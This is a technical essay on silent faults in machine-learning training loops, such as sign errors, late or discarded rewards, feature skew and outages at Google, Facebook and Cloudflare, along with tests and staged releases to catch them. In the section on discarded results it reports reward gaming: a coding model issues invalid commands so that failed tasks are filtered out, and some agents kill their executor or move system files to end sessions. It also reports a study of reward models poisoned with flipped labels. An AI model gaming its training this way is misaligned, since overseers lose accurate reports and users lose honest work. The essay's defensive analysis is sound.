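*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault taken from an outage at Google. Every day, Google trained a model on a new batch of data and deployed the result. The queries the model answered, joined with their outcomes, became the next day's training data.

An engineer refactored the serving code and introduced a bug that set one integer feature to −1 for part of the traffic. This can happen when, for instance, a request to another service fails and the code stores the error value as if it were an answer. Because −1 is a valid integer, nothing crashed, but the model made less accurate predictions for the affected traffic. The faulty queries then entered the training data, and the next model learned from them. The error would have continued to affect serving and training until someone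 found it.

Retraining can make this kind of fault harder to see. A model trained on thousands of records containing −1 learns to treat it as a normal value and to rely on other features, so its accuracy may partly recover while the bug remains. Fixing the bug can then cause a second, smaller drop in accuracy, because the live feature no longer matches what the model has learned. An online learner at MSN's settings would go through the same sequence in minutes. The closest fault in Microsoft's table is the modified browsing history, which produced the smallest gap of the five. A drop of that size could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation, which is one reason to use the data-validation tools described in the section on testing.

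The reverse problem occurs when training uses information that did not exist at the time of the decision. Suppose a visitor clicks on a sports headline and another service then adds "sports" to the visitor's history. If the training code looks up each visitor's history an hour after the decision, nearly everyone with "sports" in their history will have clicked on a sports headline. The model learns to rely on an entry that is missing when it selects a headline.

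*Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) calls this future leakage and ranks it as the most pernicious mismatch between serving and training. It covers industrial recommendation systems, some of which train on new records within seconds. The industry's standard remedy is to save a copy of all the features when the system makes the decision and attach the outcome to that copy later.

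Such copies take up a lot of storage when each user has a long history. *USDB* (2026) explains that engineers at ByteDance therefore save only the most recent actions and some timestamps, and rebuild the rest from an archive. Timestamps alone are not enough, because records can arrive late. If a visitor watches a video at 9:00 and the record reaches the database at 9:05, a decision made at 9:02 could not have used it, but a search for everything before 9:02 would include it. The engineers also need to know which records the model had received. They frequently find that a model improves in offline tests and then does worse in live experiments, and they name mismatched user histories as a primary cause.

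### Results that arrive late

Agarwal and colleagues found that without a uniform join window, the learner could gradually forget the popular articles whose clicks had come in early. The gap in their test grew from 1.3 to 1.7 when they kept the learning rate constant, as Complex did.

A uniform window still misses results that come after it closes. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measures the effect on about 16 million ad clicks published by the advertising company Criteo, where a purchase can come up to 30 days after a click. By the paper's estimate, a 12-hour window held a little under half of the information about who would eventually buy. A model that counted every purchase outside a short window as no purchase scored about two points lower on AUC, a standard measure of ranking accuracy. The difference disappeared as the window approached 30 days. The test used stored data and no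 online learner, so the predictions did not affect what anyone saw.

Losing two points of accuracy would be tolerable, but a short window can also make the learner prefer the wrong actions. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, found signs of this in a deployed online learner that chose among five push notifications for a large consumer marketplace. The company wanted conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days, but these came too late to train on, so the learner's reward was a signal from the same day. Users who gave that signal were more likely to convert. But the messages that drew the most signals tended to have the fewest conversions, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. When the researchers widened the reward window, the correlation became positive.

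Suppose 10% of users tap message A on the same day and 4% tap message B. For message A, 10% of those who tap and 1% of those who don't convert, which gives 1.9% overall. For message B, the rates are 20% and 2%, which gives 2.7% overall. Tapping predicts conversion for both messages, but a learner that maximises taps will send message A, even though it leads to fewer conversions.

The evidence from the live system is weak. Five messages in random order would show a negative correlation at least this strong about one time in 15. In a later test with five messages, a one-day reward would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, but the messages hardly differed in their effect and the business result was flat. The problem in this case was a reward window too short for the outcome, rather than a coding error.

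### Results that the training code discards

Simple arithmetic explains why Composer learned to issue invalid tool commands once the training code discarded them. Jackson and colleagues do not publish the reward values, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a given task with probability q. An honest attempt is then worth, on average,

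q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

An attempt's expected reward is negative when q, its chance of success, is below 0.5. An example with an invalid command is discarded and has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt is worth −0.6 on average, so an invalid command is the better choice. If invalid commands count as failures and earn −1, as they would after Cursor's fix, an attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

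The threshold need not be 0.5. Many training methods subtract the average reward, so only results above the average count as good. If the model succeeds at 80% of its tasks, the average reward is 0.6. When a method subtracts this overall average, a discarded example counts as an average result, and training favors an invalid command over an attempt on every task with less than an 80% chance of success.

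The filter also hides the damage. Suppose users bring 50 easy tasks, which the model completes 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it completes 20% of the time. At first it attempts them all and completes 55. Once it learns to stop partway through the hard ones, it completes only 45, but the filter removes the hard tasks from the records, so the success rate in the training data rises from 55% to 90%.

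Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks less likely to succeed, because real users notice when a model fails them. That protection works only if the users' reactions reach the learner, and here the filter removed the whole example.

Counting every failure against the model would cause other problems. In research training runs, models often work inside temporary computer environments, which can break for reasons unrelated to the model. *Avalon-M1* (2026) warns that if a broken environment returns a score of 0, the learner treats it as a real result. These false zeros are worse than random noise because they correlate with behaviour. For example, if a faulty time limit cuts off sessions that run long tests, the model will learn to test less.

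*LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, also distinguishes setup failures from failures by the agent. If the software under repair fails to build, the system reports a setup failure instead of giving the agent a reward of zero. The project also found that in 2.5% of cases the grading code applied the reference solution before running the tests, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done.

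Smaller coding errors have similar effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from language-model training, lists code that silently turns a missing reward into 0, and recommends a check that stops the program unless the reward is a number. It also lists training code that fails to separate a tool's output from the model's own text, so the model learns to imitate its tools.

These cases suggest penalising failures that the model causes and discarding or retrying those that the environment causes. This rule is hard to apply when the model can break the environment. In the *Avalon-M1* runs, some agents ended their own sessions by killing the process that executed their commands or moving system files. If the training code dropped all such sessions, an agent that expected to fail could avoid a penalty by getting its data discarded, as Composer did.

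### Facebook's failed demotions

Code that runs after a model can undo its decisions, as the editors' locks did at MSN. Facebook's News Feed had such a step, called demotion or downranking, which lowered the position of posts that fact-checkers had rated false or that the company's systems suspected of breaking its rules. The feed was a ranking system, but public accounts do not describe it as an online learner.

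The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) reports, based on a leaked internal document, that a bug introduced in 2019 had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the feed. They could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the ranking problem on March 11, 2022. Views of posts from repeat misinformation offenders rose by as much as 30% worldwide. Facebook's systems also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible risks.

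Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the incident but disputed its importance. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistent demotion on five occasions, with small, temporary increases in internal metrics, and that the bug did not affect the deletion of banned content. *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), an AFP story in The Jakarta Post, quotes him as saying that the report "vastly overstated" the bug. Osborne said the bug affected very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, objected that Osborne gave no data, and noted that the leaked account omits how many posts benefited and how many extra views they received.

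Both accounts may be accurate. A fault in code that handles half of all views puts all of those views at risk, even if few of the posts are eligible for demotion. Likewise, a 30% rise in a small category adds little to the total.

The document doesn't establish that a learner's objective was inverted. The Verge's wording, that the feed gave the posts distribution instead of suppressing them, fits a missing penalty as well as a reversed one. The models that predicted clicks and comments may have worked properly throughout. The fault could still have affected their training data, since people react to the posts they see and ranking models commonly train on those reactions, but no public evidence shows that it did.

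### Reversing a learned reward model

In OpenAI's 2019 run, the reward model scored text correctly, but later code flipped the sign of its scores. A data-processing bug can also reverse the reward model itself. The model learns from pairs of responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", so a bug that swaps the labels would teach it the opposite of what the labellers meant.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how far such an error spreads. They further trained two public reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs from a single domain, either medicine or finance. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice on the same question, with the harmful advice labeled as chosen. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains. A different language model wrote the new pairs so that a shared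 writing style could not explain the result.

Before this training, the models never preferred the harmful response. Afterwards, the Llama-based model trained on medical pairs preferred it in 86.0% of pairs from the seven domains outside medicine, which included law, careers and home safety. The version trained on financial pairs preferred it in 97.3% of pairs from the seven domains outside finance. The medical version preferred harmful relationship advice only 55% of the time but harmful home-safety advice every time.

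Training on a control set of 1,000 medical pairs, in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one, raised the preference for harm to only 9.5%, so the reversal came mostly from the content of the labels, not the extra training. The reversal had also not appeared after 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, when the Llama-based models still preferred harmful advice in fewer than one pair in ten.

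A standard test would barely have revealed the change. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the reversed Llama-based models lost 4.8 and 5.3 points from an initial 83.8. They still scored higher than the other, unmodified reward model in the study.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a wrong sign matters so much to a policy that learns from a reward model. Training compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. The update makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely, so if the reward model scores a bad response above the average, the update reinforces it. Their method gives less weight to responses that would move to the other side of the average if the reward model were slightly different.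 This helps with isolated errors but does not protect against a complete reversal, because negating every score leaves all the weights the same.

Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against their reversed models, so it is still an inference that a bad reward model would produce a harmful system. Both models came from one laboratory, nearly all the results come from single runs, and language models wrote all the advice. The reversal also seems narrower than a general preference for harmful answers. On eight open-ended questions about topics such as boredom or making money quickly, the Llama-based models scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. On the benchmark's safety questions, they lost 11.0 points after medical training and 6.6 after financial training, but their preferences did not reverse.

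## Testing a change before release

*What Broke & Why* lists six usual causes of a failed reinforcement-learning run: the data, the reward, the evaluation, the links between software frameworks, the infrastructure and the configuration. The learning algorithm is not among them, so a team that changes an online learner has to test everything around the algorithm. The tests programmers usually write often miss a reversed objective.

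### Why ordinary tests pass

A unit test runs one small piece of code on a known input and compares the output with an expected value. The person who wrote the code usually writes the expected value too, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, Vowpal Wabbit, the learning library inside the Microsoft system, minimises cost. In its tutorial on setting room temperatures, *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions*, a temperature the user liked has a cost of −1 and one the user disliked has a cost of 0. Suppose a developer believes that the library maximises reward and writes a reward function that returns 1 for a click. A test that checks for 1 would pass, but the learner would avoid clicks.

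Broader checks can also miss errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly advises developers to test the environment, the reward and the loss functions separately before training. Its sample test checks that each reward is a floating-point number, but a reward with the wrong sign would also pass that check.

Two sign errors can also cancel in one term and not in another. In the most likely reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 bug, the objective r − β log(π/ρ) became −r − β log(π/ρ). A test of the penalty with the reward r at 0, β at 0.5 and the logarithm at 2 would have missed the bug, because both versions return −1. Finding it required a test that varied the reward. With r at 1 and the logarithm at 0, the correct version returns 1 and the faulty one returns −1.

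Training curves are no better as a guide. With the news site's reversed click log, for example, the average recorded reward rises as the learner moves to less popular topics. Milder faults can also leave the curves looking normal. *TTrace* (2025) shows that a language-model training program with a silent bug had a loss and gradient size close to those of a correct program for many steps. (Gradients are the directions in which training adjusts a model.) *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an error in TRL, a library for training language models with rewards, that made the gradients wrong throughout the affected runs, even though the loss fell and the evaluation scores improved. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the specification of another model, DeepSeek-V3.

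Five other tests address these gaps. The table lists them in order of cost, with rough estimates for a system like MSN's.

| Test | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation of settings | Milliseconds | Missing values, wrong units, forbidden signs | Valid settings that the code misreads |
| Ordering | Seconds, once people have judged the examples | A reversed or missing term between the event and the reward | Outcomes absent from the examples, and most errors of size |
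| Perturbation | Seconds to minutes | A sign that is wrong in one term or for some values only | A badly chosen target |
| Learning | Seconds to minutes | A reversal inside the learner, such as confusing reward with cost | Partial reversals |
| Replay | Minutes to hours | Unexpected changes in the learner's decisions | Faults in both versions, and users' reactions to new choices |

### Validation of settings

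A validator checks a configuration against written rules and blocks the release if any value breaks one. For a feed that scores reports at −50, a rule might require the report weight to be a number between −200 and −10, which would reject 50, 0 and a blank. If the exploration rate must be a percentage from 5 to 50, the validator also rejects 0.33 typed by someone who meant 33%. A rule can also cover two settings, for example by requiring the report penalty to be at least 20 times the weight for a click. Such a rule would limit the kind of relative weakening seen in X's report penalty.

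The program that reads the settings needs a rule of its own, which is never to fill a gap with a default silently.

A validator can't check how the code will use a valid value. When engineers switch to storing penalties as positive numbers, they also change the validation rule, so a penalty of 50 passes even on servers that still add the penalty to the score, where it raises the score instead of lowering it. Renaming the setting at the same time removes most of this risk, because the old code stops when it can't find the old name, provided the team has banned silent defaults.

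### The ordering test

People judge a small set of recorded episodes as good or bad and save them in a fixed file. An episode is one decision and its results, or a longer sequence such as a car journey. Before each release, a program sends the episodes' raw events through the production code, including the joining service, the filters and the reward calculation, and checks that every good episode gets a higher reward than every bad one. Because the judgements come from people, they don't depend on the code's sign convention.

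*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) checked reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. It compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total. This short calculation was enough to expose a flaw in the design of the rewards, rather than a bug, though the rewards came from research and not from live systems.

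Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that people and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y those that only people tie. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means a complete reversal. Take three views of a feed, which people rank as a click, then no response, then a report:

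| Fault | Click | No response | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −50 | 1 |
| Report penalty missing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Report penalty reversed | 1 | 0 | 50 | −0.33 |
| Whole reward reversed | −1 | 0 | 50 | −1 |

Any score below 1 should block the release, and engineers can use the value as a hint about where to look. In a study with 11 practitioners and a small simulated task, access to the score made them 41% more likely to pick reward functions that trained good policies. This is evidence that the score helps people design rewards, but not that it helps them find bugs.

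The file needs at least one episode, with realistic timing, for every outcome that has a weight. If a report arrives after the join window closes, the view earns 0, the same as no response, and the test fails, as it should. The test should also fail if a filter discards an episode, because an episode without a reward can't be ranked. For longer episodes, *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) compares the average reward per step, so that a long failure can't outscore a success by accumulating small rewards. A team that uses a learned reward model has to include subjects where bad advice would do harm, because a general benchmark can miss a reversal, as one nearly did with Puri and Prakash's models.

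A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still penalize the bad ones far too little. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the learner would prefer driving that way to staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in six trips. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* made the same kind of calculation for the nine reward functions it examined, and none of them required safer driving than the paper's estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Including mixtures of good and bad episodes in the file would reveal this sort of error.

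### The perturbation test

In one test, a program takes a real record, changes one outcome and recalculates the reward. An extra click must never lower the reward, and an extra report must never raise it. The program needs only a list of outcomes and the direction in which each should move the reward. Because nobody has to judge the records individually, it can check thousands from ordinary traffic and find errors that appear only at unusual values.

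For example, X's code discounts posts from authors the viewer does not follow. In a system without X's floor, this discount would raise negative scores. An ordering test that used only popular posts would miss the fault. A perturbation test would find it on any record with a negative total, because marking the viewer as a follower would lower the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a related bug, in which code that rescales rewards also hides or distorts the costs meant to discourage unsafe behaviour.

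The test should change one term at a time. In OpenAI's case, raising the reward model's score while holding the penalty fixed would have lowered the objective, and the test would have failed immediately.

A rule that an extra report must never raise the reward doesn't catch a missing penalty, because a report weight of 0 leaves the reward unchanged. A stricter rule would require the reward to fall on most records. Requiring it to fall on all of them would reject legitimate caps, such as a limit on how far one view can lower the total.

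A perturbation test doesn't show whether the outcome was worth pursuing. The same-day reward in Lee and colleagues' push-notification system would have passed the test, even though it tended to favour the wrong messages.

### The learning test

The tests so far check only the number the learner receives. To test how the learner uses that number, developers can simulate a choice between two options, or arms, one of which succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. The learner must come to choose the better arm more often.

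Suppose it chooses at random on 33% of decisions and otherwise picks its favourite. A healthy learner will settle at 83.5% for the better arm, which is 67% plus half of 33%. With a reversed reward it will settle at 16.5%, so a pass mark of 70% separates the two easily. The test also needs few trials. After 200 random choices, about 100 per arm, the standard error of the difference between the observed success rates is

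√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.065

The true difference of 0.4 is six times as large, so a learner that works correctly will almost never fail by chance. With only 20 choices, it would rank the arms wrongly about 3% of the time.

The simulator should send events, such as clicks, and let the production code turn them into rewards. If it sent rewards directly, its author could repeat the sign mistake in the simulator. Developers should also run the test twice, swapping the arms for the second run, because a broken learner that always picks the first arm would otherwise have an even chance of passing.

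Vowpal Wabbit's tutorial *Contextual bandit content personalization* applies the same principle. It simulates two readers, Tom and Anna, with known preferences for articles, and tests whether the learner finds those preferences. It then changes the reward function to test whether the learner adapts, which would also expose a learning rate close to zero.

A ten-minute join window would make the test slow. Agarwal and colleagues cut the window to one second for a speed test of their system, and a new policy then appeared about seven seconds after each event. They also built a local mode that runs the whole loop on one machine against a simulator. A test with a shortened window doesn't check how the system behaves with the real window, so the ordering test has to cover that.

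The main weakness of a learning test is that a damaged learner often still learns. If one record in eight has its reward reversed, the apparent difference between the arms shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, and the learner still passes. Gou and Lu (2026) measured how much such tests miss in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, and corrupted values passing between the simulator and the training program. They set values to zero, repeated those from the previous step, or took them from the wrong simulator. When they corrupted up to 10% of the values, a test requiring a minimum improvement caught at most one run in ten. When they corrupted every value, it caught fewer than half.

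Most of the missed faults did little harm. Of 728 faulty runs that passed the checks on their learning curves, 723 produced policies that scored within or above the normal range in a clean simulator. But none of the faults reversed a reward, so the result does not show that a learning test would miss a fully reversed reward. One fault, setting every reward to zero, resembles the misleading default of 0 in the machine-rebooting example. When Gou and Lu introduced it in the pendulum task, the log showed a perfect score of 0, while the policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

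Gou and Lu recommend keeping a record on each side of the connection and comparing the two step by step. The comparison caught all 585 faulty runs in which they tried it and typically added 3% to the training time on the pendulum task. On a live site, this would mean comparing what the page showed and received with what reached the learner. But the comparison can't detect an error made before the first record. For example, if the simulator calculates the reward with the wrong sign, both records contain the same wrong number.

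### Replaying logged traffic

In a replay, engineers run recorded traffic through the system twice, once with the old settings and once with the new, and compare the actions it chooses. The comparison is useful only if the run with the old settings reproduces the original decisions exactly. Otherwise they can't tell whether a difference comes from the change or from chance.

Exact replay takes planning, because an online learner makes random choices and its policy keeps changing. The Microsoft system logs the policy, the random seed, the processing order and every reset of the learning rate. It seeds a new random-number generator for each decision with the decision's key and the application's identifier, so the choice doesn't depend on which other requests the server handled first.

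Agarwal and colleagues had not yet tested exact replay with the learner spread over several machines. Gou and Lu found that even the same physics software, run on different computers, gave results that differed in the last digit at the first step and then diverged. So the replay should use the same software and the same kind of machine as the original run.

A rewrite that should change nothing is the simplest to test, because it passes only if every decision stays the same. OpenAI's refactor was meant to be such a rewrite. If the team had saved one batch of text, labels and random seeds and run it through the old and new code, the first update would probably have differed. The live set-up made such comparisons awkward. Ziegler and colleagues report that they could often debug a live training job only by switching briefly to an offline one, and they planned to collect labels in batches in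 future. For large models on many processors, small rounding differences also prevent results from matching exactly. *TTrace* shows how to calculate the difference that rounding alone can cause, so that engineers can treat anything larger as a bug.

When a change is supposed to alter decisions, people have to review the altered decisions and judge them by raw outcomes, such as clicks and reports, as well as by the new reward. On the news site with the reversed log, the new policy would look better by its own reward but worse by clicks. The log must therefore keep both the raw outcomes and the calculated reward. Inverse propensity scoring can then use the log to estimate the new policy's results.

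Replay is the slowest of the five tests. The Microsoft learner processes about 2,000 records a second. If a system receives 1,000 requests a second, replaying an hour of traffic would take half an hour, and replaying a full day would take 12 hours. A team might therefore replay an hour of traffic for each change and a full day before a major release.

Comparing the two versions also misses any fault that both contain. *Plumbline* (2026) makes this point about checks on language-model training, where two runs of a framework share the code for a newly added model and so can produce the same wrong result. Its remedy is to compare the framework with the model's official release.

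### The Vowpal Wabbit bug

Exact replay helped Agarwal and colleagues diagnose a model at MSN that was performing badly. Developers tend to treat a learning library as a black box and look for the fault elsewhere. Replay let the team quickly rule out its own components, which left the learning library, Vowpal Wabbit, as the remaining possible source of the fault.

The team had started the model from another model, whose training data covered too narrow a range of values. This triggered a bug in the library that reset the lowest and highest values the model could predict, and the new limits did not fit the actual rewards of −1 and 0. The paper does not report the new limits. If they had been 0 and 1, for example, the library would have raised every prediction between −1 and 0 to 0, and all the articles would have looked equally good.

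The rewards were correct in this case, so the ordering and perturbation tests would have passed. A learning test that began with an untrained model would probably have passed too, because the bug appeared only in a model that had been initialized from another model. Developers should therefore also run the learning test from a saved production model. The test should use the same reward values as the live system, because a simulator that uses rewards of 0 and 1 might never reach the faulty range.

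### Checking the data

All five tests can pass even when the records that feed the learner are wrong. Large companies check those records with data-validation systems. The best-documented of these systems serve models that retrain periodically, so their checks would have to run far more often for an online learner.

The system that Breck and colleagues described at Google in 2019 combines four methods. A schema states the type and permitted values of each feature, and the system rejects records that break it. A rule against negative numbers would have caught the −1 values in Google's outage, but a rule that only required an integer would not. The system also compares each batch with the previous one to find sudden shifts. It detects training-serving skew, a mismatch between the features a model used live and those it trains on, by matching and comparing the two sets of records. Finally, it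 generates artificial records that satisfy the schema and feeds them to the training code. If the code takes the logarithm of a feature and the schema allows zero, this test exposes the conflict before a zero appears in real data.

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, found that such checks were not precise enough at Meta. Engineers there received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30%, and so many alerts were false that they silenced them. The team's replacement, GATE, works in four steps:

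1. It summarises each day's data with six statistics per feature, such as the mean and the share of values present.
2. It expresses each statistic as a distance from its recent average, measured in standard deviations.
3. It averages these distances over groups of correlated features, so that one fault doesn't set off hundreds of alerts.
4. It compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alert if even those are far away. A Sunday can thus match other Sundays.

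The team tested GATE on two Instagram systems that predict clicks, using about a month of data from the summer of 2022 and at least 20,000 features for each. They set every method to catch 90% of the bad days and measured its precision, the share of alerts that were genuine. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one system and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1. The 2.9 figure comes from perhaps five to ten bad days. On the other system, roughly half of all days counted as bad.

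At that setting, one bad day in ten still goes undetected. GATE also needs about a week of history before its alerts are useful. A daily check would come too late for a learner like MSN's, which deploys 288 policies a day. Testing each new model on held-back data doesn't solve the problem, because the held-back records probably contain the same corruption, as Shankar and colleagues point out.

More importantly for detecting a reversed objective, GATE monitors the features, which a sign error in the reward code doesn't change at first. A team could also monitor the recorded reward. On the news site, a reversed log would move the average reward from about 3% to 97%, which would be easy to notice. But if a coding assistant earns 1 for an accepted suggestion and −1 for a rejected one, and users accept half of them, reversing the reward leaves its distribution unchanged, with an average of 0.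 Labels for a reward model always have this problem, because every pair contains one chosen and one rejected response even if the code swaps them.

*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) uses language models to read the code that processes the data, infer what it assumes and write tests for those assumptions. In the paper's invented example, a travel company's program e-mails customers whose bookings are complete, and it crashes when one of them has no address. A check based on sample data alone had missed the connection between booking status and e-mail address. On a benchmark of 60 tasks, PrismaDV beat the other methods by more than 26 points on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of errors found. It would probably help less with an inverted reward, because it assumes that the code works correctly on the sample. A test derived from a reward function with the wrong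 sign could easily repeat the error, as a developer's own unit test would.

*It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) reports how practitioners test machine-learning systems before release. Some generate mock data, and some try a model on samples that shift from week to week, to imitate changes they have seen in production. They found it hard to test systems properly with artificial data and consistently said that nothing replaces a comparison on real users.

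## Releasing configuration, flags and new models in stages

In a staged release, a change goes to a few real users first and reaches the others only if the measurements stay good. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had long released its software this way, but it sent configuration changes to every server within seconds. Two such changes caused large outages in late 2025.

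### Cloudflare's feature file, November 2025

One of Cloudflare's products gives each request a bot score, which websites can use to block automated visitors. A machine-learning model computes the score from a set of features, and the servers read the list of features from a configuration file. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes to keep up with new kinds of bot, and each new file went to the whole network at once. Cloudflare constantly updates the model from its traffic but does not describe it as learning from the results of its own decisions, so it is only similar to an online learner.

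*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions that engineers made at 11:05 UTC. A query that built the feature file for Cloudflare's bot-detection model looked up a table's columns without specifying the database, so under the new permissions it also found a second set of the same columns. The file more than doubled in size. It normally held about 60 features, but now exceeded the 200 for which the servers had reserved memory.

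Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the program that handles each request. The newer version had no code to handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running without an error but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people.

An automated test detected the crashes within three minutes, but the engineers needed three hours to restore most traffic. They had been updating the database cluster in stages, so every five minutes the query produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the cluster ran it. The network kept failing and recovering, which looked like an attack. The suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. Eventually the engineers stopped the system from generating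 new files and put back an old one.

The permission change was released in stages, but this gave no protection because the file built from the database went everywhere at once. An online learner has the same weakness wherever a database supplies its features or rewards. The older proxy's silent failure would also be more dangerous for a learner than the crash. A news site that used the bot score to keep automated clicks out of its training data would have discarded every record, and its own software would have reported no error.

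### The kill switch, December 2025

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers began raising the amount of each request that their firewall holds for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They made this change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular web framework, and released it gradually (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size and was not needed at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a flag that disables a rule quickly. The kill switch used the configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

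Before Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025, its engineers had staged a change that looked risky but sent out another, which looked harmless, all at once. The second change disabled a rule. The method they used had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The older proxy skipped the rule as intended, then looked for its results, found none and failed. The bug had been in the code for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic returned errors for some 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system designed to improve reliability had set off the failure.

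### Snapstone, and an outage on the way to it

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the remedy, which the company announced as complete on May 1, 2026. A new internal system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverts it automatically if the servers' health worsens. A package can hold a data file like November's or a single flag like December's. Cloudflare's servers now also "fail stale", which means they keep the last good configuration if they cannot read a new one. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November change would now stop after affecting a small percentage of traffic. Meta also uses canaries, progressive rollouts and health checks for its settings, according to its *Trust But Canary* (2026).

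If a server in an online-learning system fails stale, meaning it rejects new reward settings and keeps the old ones, it will produce training records under different rules from the other servers, much as Knight Capital's eighth server ran different code from the rest. The learner can separate those records only if each one is labeled with the settings that produced it.

Cloudflare had another outage while it was building the remedy. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an automated clean-up task that should have removed only the blocks of customers' internet addresses awaiting deletion. The task left a value in its request empty, so the server returned every block. The task worked through the list step by step and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer found it and shut it down, some 50 minutes after the first withdrawal. The slow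 pace left time to save the other three-quarters, but no automatic check had stopped the task, and restoring the lost settings took up most of the six-hour incident.

### The release procedure for a learner's settings

Take again the feed whose engineers decide to store penalties as positive numbers, so that the report weight changes from −50 to 50.

The release starts with a review of how the change affects the values servers use. A tool reads the current values from the running servers and shows what they would become under the new settings, after all defaults, flags and manual edits have taken effect. For this change, the reviewer should see that a report still lowers the reward by 50 on servers with the new code but raises it by 50 on servers with the old code. The tool should also show the ratios between weights, to catch shifts like the one in X's report penalty. If a program generates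 the settings, the tool should compare the generated files. Nobody at Cloudflare had edited the feature file, but a comparison would have shown a jump from about 60 features to more than 200.

The system then gives the new settings a version number and logs it with every decision. The Microsoft system of Agarwal and colleagues already records the ID of the policy behind each decision, and the version of the reward settings should be recorded too. Computing the number from the effective values is safest, because two servers with different values then can never report the same version. The reward also needs a version number. With a ten-minute join window, a decision made at 12:00 under version 7 may get its reward at 12:10 from code using version 8. The joining service should either calculate the reward using the decision's version or record both numbers.

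The next stage is shadow running, in which the new settings process live traffic without affecting anyone. The old code still supplies the learner's training rewards, while the new code calculates a second reward for each event and only logs it. In the feed example, the two rewards should be identical. If a change is meant to alter the rewards, a second learner can train on the new ones without serving users, and inverse propensity scoring can estimate how its policy would perform on raw clicks and reports. This estimate can be almost immediate; when Agarwal and colleagues replayed MSN traffic through a running system, scores for alternative policies appeared about ten seconds after each interaction.

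A shadow learner receives all the traffic and puts no user at risk, so it is the best place to catch a complete reversal. It cannot show how users respond over time to a changed page or whether the new code fails when serving real requests, so the canary tests both.

The canary might start at 1% of traffic, then grow to 5%, 25% and 100%. (The size it needs depends on the harm it has to detect, and the calculation is in the section on alarms.) Each step must last long enough for the change to pass through the whole learning loop. At MSN's settings, the first policy trained on new rewards appears after about 15 minutes, so a five-minute canary would compare two groups that still had the same policy. For Composer, Cursor's coding model, a step would have to last more than five hours.

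Cloudflare often releases changes to its free customers first. This protects paying customers, but it makes the canary group different from the rest of the customers. A fair comparison is therefore between free customers who have the change and free customers who still have the old settings.

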